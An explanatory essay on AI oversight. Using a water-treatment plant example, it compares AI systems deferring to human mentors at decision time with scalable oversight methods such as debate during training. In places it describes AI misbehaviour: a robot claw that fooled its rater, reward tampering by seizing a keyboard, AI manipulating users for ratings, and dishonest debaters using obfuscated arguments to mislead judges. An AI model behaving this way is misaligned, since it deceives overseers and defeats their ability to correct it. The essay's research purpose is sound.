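# Deference at decision time and scalable oversight at training time

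## Two points at which a person can correct an AI

Human oversight of AI means that a person or group watches what an AI system does, corrects it, and answers for the results. This depends on their being able to tell good behaviour from bad. People can mostly do so with ordinary software, but less reliably with systems that work faster than their users or know more than they do. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, point out that experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell a program's blunders from its brilliant moves, even though those games have fixed rules and a clear winner.

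Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. The first is deference at decision time, in which an AI stops in the middle of its work and either hands the choice to its overseer (the person or group responsible for its behaviour) or waits for the overseer's approval before it continues. The second is scalable oversight, in which developers try to get the behaviour right beforehand, using training methods that let weaker judges supervise a stronger system.

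### One decision, followed through time

Suppose an AI runs the chemical dosing at a water-treatment plant. Overnight, a storm muddies the river that feeds the plant, and the AI proposes a dosing sequence that the duty engineer has never seen. It would hold back the coagulant (the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it) for twenty minutes, then add it in two doses well above the usual range, with the chlorine turned down in between. The engineer knows the plant well but cannot tell whether this is a clever way to treat unusual water or would send badly disinfected water into the mains.

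The case goes somewhat beyond recommended practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and counterparts in six other countries, advises operators to limit an AI's active control of such plants unless a human is in the loop, and to keep a fallback to manual control or traditional automation. It advises even more firmly against letting large language models make safety decisions there. It also warns that staff may misinterpret an AI's outputs and act wrongly on them, so having a human in the loop does not remove the difficulty.

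The developer trained the AI long before the storm. During training, people can change what the AI is inclined to propose by rating sample plans and rewarding the better ones, which shifts its behaviour on every later night. The raters can spend a week on a single plan, and a bad plan harms no one because the water is simulated. But they can't see the actual river on the night of the storm.

In the minutes before the AI acts, the engineer can change only the action. She can let the sequence run, stop it, or substitute her own dose, but the AI's general inclinations stay the same. This moment matters because many actions, such as releasing water from the plant, can't be undone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a record, sending a message and committing a financial transaction, and adds that an early irreversible step can limit the corrections available at every later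 step.

By morning the laboratory results are in, and the engineer can label the sequence good or bad. Her label comes too late to affect the water already in the pipes, but it can be used in later training. Tallinn and Ngo suggest treating development as an ongoing cycle in which users send back evaluations that help align future AIs. On that view, her label is more training data, so a person can correct the AI at two points, during training and just before it acts. The label can also be wrong. Tallinn and Ngo recount an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

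If the AI asks the engineer about the strange sequence, it halts because the water is unlike anything in its records, and the town gets either her own dose or the AI's dose after she has judged it. This requires the AI to recognize that it is unsure, so an AI that is confidently wrong never asks.

Prior training affects whether the AI would propose a bad sequence at all. Suppose the developer's raters had judged thousands of storm-night plans, with other AI systems pointing out what each plan would do to the chlorine level. The AI would then be less prone to this kind of mistake, whether or not anyone competent was on shift. But if the raters had misjudged plans of this type, the AI would have learned the mistake in training, and nothing in the training method would catch it on the night.

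### Two kinds of query

"Asking the engineer" can mean two quite different things, and a good deal of the disagreement about deference turns on which one is meant.

When the AI asks the engineer to take over, she chooses the dose. The formal literature calls an overseer in this role a mentor. She doesn't need to understand the AI's plan, since she can ignore it and dose as she would on any night when the water is muddy. She can therefore always answer this kind of request, at least while there is time to act. But the result is limited by her skill, so if the AI had found a better treatment, the town does not get it.

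*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for when such a handover pays. Write L(AI) for the loss the AI expects if it acts, L(expert) for the loss it expects if the expert acts, and c for the cost of the query. The AI should defer when

L(AI) > L(expert) + c.

As the AI improves, the left side falls and the rule requires fewer handovers. Where the AI is better than the engineer, the rule requires none. But the rule depends on the AI estimating both losses accurately, and an AI that underestimates its own errors will keep decisions it should hand over. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so an engineer who rarely takes over may get worse at it each year, which would raise the right side.

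In a request for judgement, the AI proposes a plan and the engineer approves or refuses it. If she approves a good plan, the town gets the full benefit of the AI's skill, but she has to assess the plan first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need before they can intervene effectively, including authority, relevant expertise, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. The duty engineer has the authority and presumably the willingness, but she lacks the expertise to assess this sequence, and rules about who must sign won't give it to her.

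A hypothetical example shows how much an engineer's ability to judge an AI's plans matters. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 plans the AI proposes are bad. An engineer who cannot tell good plans from bad ones, and who refuses a fifth of them on a vague sense of unease, turns away 10 bad plans and 190 good ones. Of the 800 she approves, 40 are bad, which is still 5 per cent. If she had the same power to refuse plans but enough expertise to refuse 80 per cent of the bad ones and only 10 per cent of the good, she would approve 865 plans, of which 10 would be bad, or about 1.2 per cent.

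Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drew this contrast theoretically in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent lets a mentor choose some of its actions, whereas in earlier proposals a mentor blocks dangerous actions as they come up. They conceded that blocking is better if the mentor can recognise risky actions, because it disturbs a successful agent so little. But they worried that in a complex environment a mentor might never take some dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it.

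I think the water plant makes that worry easy to believe.

In thirty years on the job, the engineer would never have turned the chlorine down between two heavy doses of coagulant, so the town is safe from that error when she doses by hand. But she may well approve the same sequence if she sees it on a screen beside a tidy forecast, because her safe habits help her much less in judging a plan than in doing the dosing herself.

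Commercial products already use both queries, mostly for tasks whose results users can judge. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that used a web browser on a user's behalf, which OpenAI later folded into ChatGPT. It asked the user to take over for logins and payment details, and to confirm before it submitted an order or sent an email. Most people can tell whether a grocery order is the one they wanted. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat the user's role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to seek approval. They also warn that disengaged users may approve requests without checking them, and that involving users in material too complex for them to follow may introduce errors the agent alone would have avoided.

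### The capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseer on a given task. The engineer may be well ahead of the AI on a sticking valve but well behind it on the chemistry of storm water. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study such gaps while human experts can still check the results. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and specialists grade the outcome only at the end. In the paper's example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of debunked research and uninformed social media writing.

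The size of the gap also depends on who is overseeing the AI and how much time they have. A water chemist with a free week might settle the question of the dosing sequence. The developer can hire that chemist for training, but the plant is unlikely to have one on the night shift, and the state of the river won't allow a week's delay. The gap for the same AI can therefore be narrow in training and wide in use.

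Scalable oversight has had more than one definition. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to work from 2016 on making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Here the term covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable as the supervised system grows more capable than its supervisor. In debate, for example, two AI systems might argue for and against the dosing sequence in front of a judge who could not have assessed it unaided. Other methods include amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones, and weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on a weaker one's labels.

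These methods are still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

### Substitutes, complements and three positions

Whether to use one remedy or both depends on how they interact. Two methods are substitutes if improving one lowers the value of adding the other. Suppose 50 of every thousand plans are bad, and an expert engineer stops 40 of them. If better training cuts the bad plans to 10, she would stop only 8, so her approval step would be worth less.

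Two methods are complements if improving one raises the value of adding the other. The engineer who refused plans at random stopped 10 of the 50 bad ones. If training reduces the number of bad plans to 40 but also teaches the AI to explain its reasoning so clearly that she catches 80 per cent of them, she stops 32. A single training programme could easily both reduce the number of bad plans and make the remaining ones easier to catch, and the definitions don't determine which effect would be larger.

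One of three positions is to rely on the AI asking a person for help while it acts. Its supporters point out that nobody can foresee every situation in training and that some errors can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves under stated assumptions that an agent can learn to do well in such a setting by asking a mentor, and can ask less and less often as it learns.

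Another position is that scarce expertise is better used for oversight during training, when there is time to apply it and one good judgement can improve many later decisions. The duty engineer at three in the morning is very poorly placed to judge a difficult plan, and she can review only a handful.

The remaining position is to combine them. One way is to train an AI to know when to ask. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned a later version of Operator on data meant to teach it when to seek confirmation and when to refuse. Scalable oversight can also be used when the AI is choosing an action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have several weaker overseers score each action a stronger agent might take. The more an action's scores differ from those of a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring, the larger its penalty. The system gives the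 penalty more weight after harmful outcomes and less after safe ones. At the plant, the overseers might compare the strange sequence with yesterday's dose. The engineer would still not understand the chemistry, but she would have help judging the plan.

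## The case for asking while acting

The case for having an AI ask for help while it works starts from the fact that training cannot cover every situation. A developer can simulate thousands of storms, for example, but a real flood will eventually differ from all of them, and machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) accept that a developer could train an agent entirely in a laboratory where no mistake does lasting harm. But they argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after training, so high-stakes applications need a designated supervisor whom the agent can ask for help.

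Learning by trial and error on the job won't fill the gap. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, so if it avoids both it gives up the high reward, and if it tries one it risks permanent low reward. No learning algorithm can reliably do well here without some further assumption.

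Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error or that someone periodically resets it to the start. Neither assumption holds once a town has drunk badly disinfected water. Other work gives the agent advance knowledge of what is dangerous, such as an exact safety constraint. This helps only with dangers the developer can list, and Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider listing them infeasible in a sufficiently complex environment. The remaining option is to let the agent ask for help. A person who already knows which action leads to Hell can steer the agent away from it without anyone having to try it.

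### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that plans for the worst outcome it considers reasonably likely and hands over to a mentor when the mentor might do much better. The design is an idealisation, meant to show how a cautious agent should behave if computing power were no obstacle.

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation and reward. The agent gives every model some initial weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each step, so models that predict well gain weight.

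It then keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction β, and ignores the rest. Suppose the AI at the water plant has four hypotheses about tonight's water and two plans to choose from. The invented numbers below give the value of each plan (its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1) under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Belief | Strange sequence | Ordinary dose |
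|---|---|---|---|
| The dirt clumps as usual | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The dirt clumps slowly | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Something in the water uses up chlorine | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A sensor is faulty | 2% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With β at 0.95, the top two hypotheses add up to only 90 per cent, so the agent keeps the chlorine hypothesis as well and drops the faulty sensor. It scores each plan by its worst value among the hypotheses it has kept, and chooses the plan whose worst value is highest. In symbols, it follows the policy

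π(β) = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) ],

where M(β) is the set of world-models it has kept and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π if world-model ν is true. The strange sequence scores 0.1 and the ordinary dose 0.5, so the agent gives the ordinary dose. An agent that maximised average value would have gone for the strange sequence, by about 0.80 to 0.59. So would a less pessimistic one: with β at 0.85 the chlorine hypothesis falls below the cut, and the strange sequence wins by 0.8 to 0.6. In effect, β sets how improbable a danger has to be before the agent disregards it.

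Pessimism discourages exploration, and an agent that never explores may never learn that a better option was safe. The mentor makes up for this. The agent keeps a separate set of beliefs about how the mentor behaves, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. Call this value X. Let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan, and let Z be a random positive number, drawn for instance evenly between 0 and 2. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if

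X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

In the example, Y is 0.5. If the draw gives an X of 0.7, the mentor looks 0.2 better than the agent's worst case. The agent then asks if Z is below 0.2, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If X is 0.5 or less, it doesn't ask. When Y is zero, every plan the agent has is worthless under some hypothesis it takes seriously, and it always asks.

This rule is narrower than "ask whenever you are unsure", because even a very unsure agent makes the decision itself if it expects the mentor to do no better.

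### What pessimism buys

With probability 1, any shortfall of the pessimistic policy's value below the mentor's tends to zero over time, so in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor. The probability that the agent asks the mentor also tends to zero, because it is roughly the chance that the mentor could do much better, and that chance shrinks as the shortfall disappears.

The safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before. E might be chlorine falling below a certain level at the far end of the town, or something that no one at the plant has ever thought of. Cohen and Hutter consider a twin of the true world that is identical to it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the evidence never changes the agent's relative belief in the two. If β is high enough,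 the twin stays in the set of models that the agent keeps, and any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action, or calls the mentor if every action scores zero, without anyone having to tell it what E is or that E is bad.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the agent's initial belief in the twin. This shows how much pessimism the theorem needs. If the agent starts with a one-in-a-million belief in the twin, then a 99 per cent assurance requires β to be 0.99999999. At a β of 0.95 the bound is empty for every event whose twin starts with less than 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor run things for a while first, so that the agent begins with a much stronger belief in the true world, and the twin's share rises with it. But the ratio between the two stays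 where it was, so an event that the agent's initial beliefs make very far-fetched still calls for extreme pessimism.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism would make an agent less inclined to tamper with its own reward. Suppose operators type the reward in at a keyboard. One world-model might equate reward with whatever someone types there, and another with how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from seizing the keyboard once to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values the seizure at the lower of the two models' estimates, which is presumably small.

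Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor-models. Both sets of models can be enormous, which makes this assumption less restrictive than it sounds but also makes the agent's beliefs intractable to compute. Rewards in the true world must stay above some fixed positive amount, so that the agent does not call the mentor for ever. For the safety theorem, a computer must be able to check, within limits that the designer sets in advance, whether E has happened. The performance results also give no time by which the agent will perform well. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but traps, meaning situations that the agent can't get out of, make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. Their agent is tractable only when its world-models are very simple, and they offer it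 as something for practical designs to approximate.

### Avoiding catastrophe without the Bayesian machinery

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues looked for a guarantee that does not depend on computing beliefs about every possible world. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The aim is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period.

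The product matters because averages hide this kind of risk. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe every night has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of getting through a thousand nights is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and it has to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Ordinary theories of online learning (learning from a stream of decisions) require only that the average regret per step go to zero, which allows any number of disasters if they are spread thinly enough.

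The agent never observes its payoffs. The staff of a water plant find out in the morning whether there was a disaster, but never how likely one had been. All the agent's information comes from seeing what the mentor does when it asks, so it needs some way to carry an answer over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x is the present situation, x′ an earlier one, m(·) the mentor's action and μ the payoff, then for some constant L

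|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Borrowing the mentor's action from a similar situation does little harm. Plaut and colleagues later illustrated this with X-rays. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot probably carry much the same cancer risk, so advice about one should serve for the other. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description of the situation would have to represent the two spots as very different.

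Even with this assumption, the general result is discouraging. By Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries (one that grows more slowly than T) has worst-case regret that goes to 1, the maximum. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof relies on many tiny errors adding up. It divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, and arranges them so that knowing the answer in one section doesn't help the agent find the answer in another. With 100 million decisions, a million sections, 100,000 queries and an L of 1, the agent makes no queries in at least nine-tenths of the sections. It must guess there, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds at most a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe,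 but the agent makes about 45 million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

Theorem 5.2 avoids this by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The policy must belong to a class that the agent knows in advance and that has finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of answers a class can produce. In the VC case, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on particular values. Under these conditions, the regret and the rate of asking go to zero.

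The algorithm keeps a weighted pool of candidate policies, each a guess about how the mentor behaves. Occasionally, at random, the agent asks the mentor what to do and shifts weight towards the candidates that match the answer. On most steps, it draws a candidate from the pool and considers the action that candidate would take. It then looks for the most similar situation in which it asked and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks; otherwise it acts. Because of the weighting, the agent rarely departs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm when it does.

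The agent's queries may take a long time to become rare. The bound on their number grows as T to the power of (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension the exponent is 5/6, so, ignoring constants, the bound for a million decisions is 100,000 queries, or one decision in ten. With ten dimensions the exponent is 41/42 and the bound is about 720,000 queries, or nearly three decisions in four. It would take 10 to the power of 42 decisions to bring that rate down to one in ten. With its constants set to one, the accompanying safety bound limits regret over a million ten-dimensional decisions to about 7, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1.

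These are worst-case upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less. Still, ten numbers would describe little of a water plant's condition in a storm.

### Errors that spoil everything after them

An agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe might never produce any water. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards, in an environment where some actions are irreversible, there are infinitely many possible states, and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues show that the algorithm needs no change. They split the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. An algorithm whose total regret vanishes in the catastrophe-avoidance model rarely departs from the mentor in ways that matter, so it can't drift far from the states the mentor would have visited. Multiplying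 that vanishing regret by the number of steps, T, gives a total that grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

Regret here is the agent's shortfall from the mentor, rather than the usual shortfall from the best possible policy. The mentor and the agent each run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, close to the maximum.

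Plaut and colleagues point out that Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem is more lenient because it compares the two policies from whatever state the agent has already reached. An agent that had poisoned the town would pass if it then did as well as an engineer who took over a poisoned town. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events covers that case, but only if the agent is pessimistic enough. The 2025 benchmark counts the damage against the agent directly.

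The extension also lowers the bound on queries to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). For a million decisions, that is about 32,000 queries with one dimension and 534,000 with ten, again ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as only barely sublinear when n is large, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm requires a perfect measure of how far the present situation is from earlier ones. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

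They also suggest giving the agent a set of examples collected beforehand, which is a partial concession to the supporters of training. Their agent begins with no prior knowledge and learns only by asking, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. The examples would remove that need and could greatly improve the bounds.

### Questions that fit the situation

The agents described so far ask what to do. An AI can also ask what people want, and supporters have an argument for this that doesn't depend on the possibility of catastrophe.

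The usual way to teach an AI what people want is reward learning. People give feedback on sample behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI then optimises that model's score. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. It must learn the function while it works, from what the person does and how they answer its questions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compares the two approaches.

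One advantage of learning while acting is that the agent can choose its questions to fit its circumstances, whereas a developer who gathers feedback in advance has to guess which preferences will matter. Suppose the AI at the plant doesn't know whether the town would rather have cloudy water or run its reservoir low. It puts the chance that the town worries more about the reservoir at 60 per cent. Closing the river intake would be worth 2 if the town worries more about the reservoir and 9 if it worries more about cloudy water. Treating the cloudy water would be worth 10 and 2 respectively. Without asking, the AI's best choice is to treat the water, which is worth 6.8 on average. If it asks first, it can always choose the better plan, for an average of 9.6, so the answer is worth 2.8. Now suppose a second well is available that would be worth 10 either way. The answer is then worth nothing,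 since the AI should use the well whatever the town prefers.

The question is the same in both cases, and whether it is worth asking depends only on the state of the plant that night. A developer could include the question in training, but would have to include thousands like it, most of which would never matter, and would still miss some that did.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), which applies the framework to training AI assistants, says assistance games also remove incentives for deception. An assistant whose reward depends on what the user really wants gains nothing by merely looking helpful. But the framework has been hard to use at scale. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and had about ten or fewer possible settings of the reward. The *AssistanceZero* environment has about 10 to the power of 400 possible goals.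 In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated version of the game. They measure regret against the best joint policies, in hindsight, that the person and the assistant could have followed, which is a more ambitious benchmark than the mentor alone.

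This argument may not carry over to present systems. An assistance game makes the assistant uncertain about the goal by definition, but a neural network trained on many examples will reason that way only if training happens to produce such reasoning.

The framework also gives the person an informational advantage. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version, the human observes a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only what the human does. This fits the question of whether the town minds cloudy water, because the engineer can find out and the AI has to take her word for it, but it fits storm-water chemistry poorly. An AI that knows far more than its overseers about how to reach a goal may still need to ask them which goal to pursue, and they may answer that well even if they cannot tell it how much coagulant to use.

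### When the AI knows more than its mentor

If the AI understands the water better than anyone at the plant, the guarantees for agents with mentors still hold up better than one might expect, because they all rely on the agent asking its mentor to take over. This avoids the danger, which Cohen and Hutter also note, that a mentor may fail to recognise a disastrous plan that she would never carry out herself.

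The remaining guarantee is that the agent will do at least as well as the mentor. Whether it will do better is much less certain, and the evidence in Cohen and Hutter's paper is thin. Their Theorem 15 concerns a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of one half. The mentor's average reward is three-quarters, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This shows that an agent can outperform a mentor, but here the agent only had to choose heads more often than a mentor who already chose it half the time.

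The strange dosing sequence is a different case, because the engineer would never use it. One of Cohen and Hutter's corollaries is called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that a computer can identify such actions within the set limits. This follows directly from the safety theorem, because the twin world works the same way for anything new, whether or not it is disastrous. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore not use the sequence, even if it is a brilliant treatment for muddy water.

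Cohen and Hutter expect their agent to outperform people, though their argument is informal. An agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal and people plainly aren't, so a moderately pessimistic agent should fall somewhere in between. To test this for an agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent likely to be real. They answer "very often", with some hesitation. That seems right for 99 per cent, but the safety theorem may require a β with eight nines, and it is much harder to say how often people overlook patterns that certain. The argument that the agent will outperform people is therefore weakest at the settings of β that make the agent safest.

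A stronger result exists in a simpler setting. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy (2019) proved that an agent can obtain asymptotically optimal reward from a suboptimal mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one. The proof assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses. An engineer who sometimes chooses the best dose can teach an agent to use it every time, but this fails when the capability gap is so large that the engineer would never consider that dose.

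Plaut and colleagues' agent has even less room to improve on its mentor. It never observes rewards and learns only from what the mentor does, so it cannot discover that another action would have been better. It imitates carefully and can detect when it has strayed too far from its examples. This is useful at a plant with a good engineer and a new machine, but much less useful if the plant bought the machine to make better decisions than the engineer.

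The floor also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the engineer herself is 99.9 per cent safe each night, an agent with no regret at all still has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand nights safely. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." This limit applies more often than an engineer's general record would suggest, because the agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar. Water that resembles nothing in the plant's records is probably new to the engineer as well, so her thousands of uneventful nights are little evidence of how safely she will handle it.

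The agent may also call her at an awkward moment. In all of these models, the mentor chooses a single action in whatever state the agent has reached. An engineer who would never have turned the chlorine down between two heavy doses may find it already turned down when the AI becomes unsure and hands over to her. Cohen and Hutter's theorem limits the chance that the agent will cause an unprecedented event, but it explicitly excludes events the mentor causes. For those, they assume the mentor won't cause a catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable if the engineer has run the plant her own way all night, but harder to justify if she has just inherited a half-finished plan she doesn't understand.

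## The case for overseeing during training

An engineer who takes over in the middle of a storm has minutes to deal with a plan she doesn't understand. Supporters of scalable oversight would rather have her, and people better qualified than she is, oversee the AI before the plant switches it on. If developers could reward the right behaviour even on problems that no rater can solve, the AI would choose good doses at machine speed, and nobody would have to approve them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, call alignment (getting an AI to act as people want) a training-time problem, because the behaviour and incentives of a finished system are hard to fix.

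Suppose the AI adjusts its pumps every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. If it asked the engineer about one in ten of these decisions, and she needed five minutes for each answer, one day's questions would take her 72 hours. With a trained policy (the rule the AI uses to turn observations into actions), the AI can act without waiting for her answers.

Oversight during training then depends on whether the developer can get the rewards right. This is easy for tasks people can demonstrate, such as labeling photographs, and for tasks they can judge even if they can't perform them, such as making a robot do a backflip. The strange dosing sequence is harder, because the raters can neither produce it nor judge it on sight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system, where seeing how each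 design turns out would take ten years. If the developer instead rewards something quicker to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, the AI may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to give raters enough help to judge such tasks. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant to train an AI to perform better than the flawed ratings it learns from.

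### Debate

Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system's reward is its probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses. Nobody assigns either system to lie, and both may defend the same answer. They can be copies of a single model, which keeps them evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

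Suppose the question is which dose to use tonight, and one system proposes the strange sequence. Its opponent objects that twenty minutes of weakly chlorinated water will reach the north of the town. The first system replies that this water will mix with several hours' supply in the storage tank. The opponent answers that the north main bypasses the tank at night. The engineer can settle that by checking the valve log, so she can judge the plan soundly without understanding its chemistry. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the broader hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the reasons for it should eventually lead back to something a person fully understood.

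The debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. A complete case for the sequence would cover every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. But an opponent trying to win will raise the objection most likely to succeed, so if that one fails, the others probably would too. A system that changes its answer partway through loses, even if the new answer is better.

People still have to judge the debates, and their time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggest having people judge a sample of debates and training a model to predict their verdicts. The model can then judge most of the rest. It can be less capable than the debaters, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

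The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep the lie consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one conflict. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. In one example, the honest player points to the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green above or below that spot. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play, but they say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

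If it does hold, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to suggest how far this could extend a judge's reach. They replace the person with a program H that has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the problems in a class called P. If an AI supplies a solution x and H only checks it, H can handle the larger class NP, where the answer is yes if

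there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

An opponent who may reply with any objection y adds another layer:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds a layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

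Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose one system states how many primes there are below 1,048,576. It must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half in the same way. After twenty rounds only one number remains, so besides the addition, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of testing about a million numbers.

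Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes perfect play and a judge who gets the last step right. Their one machine-learning test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a model that saw only six pixels of each image, which an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing. It identified the right digit for 88.9 per cent of images, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels. When the liar did not have to commit to a false answer beforehand, accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. The judge did not have to understand any arguments, so the test does not show how well people judge real debates.

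### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found remedies for most of the dishonest debaters' many tricks. For instance, if a debater made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning was convenient, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

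Suppose both AI systems have learned from thousands of simulated storms that a sequence like tonight's always leaves some stretch of pipe short of chlorine, though neither can tell which stretch. The dishonest system divides the town into eight districts, each district into eight neighbourhoods and each neighbourhood into eight stretches of pipe, and claims that all 512 stretches will be fine. Its opponent knows this is false but has to guess the district, neighbourhood and stretch, so it has one chance in 512 of finding the fault. The engineer will almost certainly check a stretch where the chlorine is adequate.

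She can't just distrust arguments like this. If all 512 stretches were fine, a dishonest opponent could still object that one of them must be bad and that it didn't know which. In both cases she would see a long argument, one system that defends it, one that disputes it, and a spot check that finds no error. The honest system also can't easily convey what it found in the simulations, because it has no short argument for those findings.

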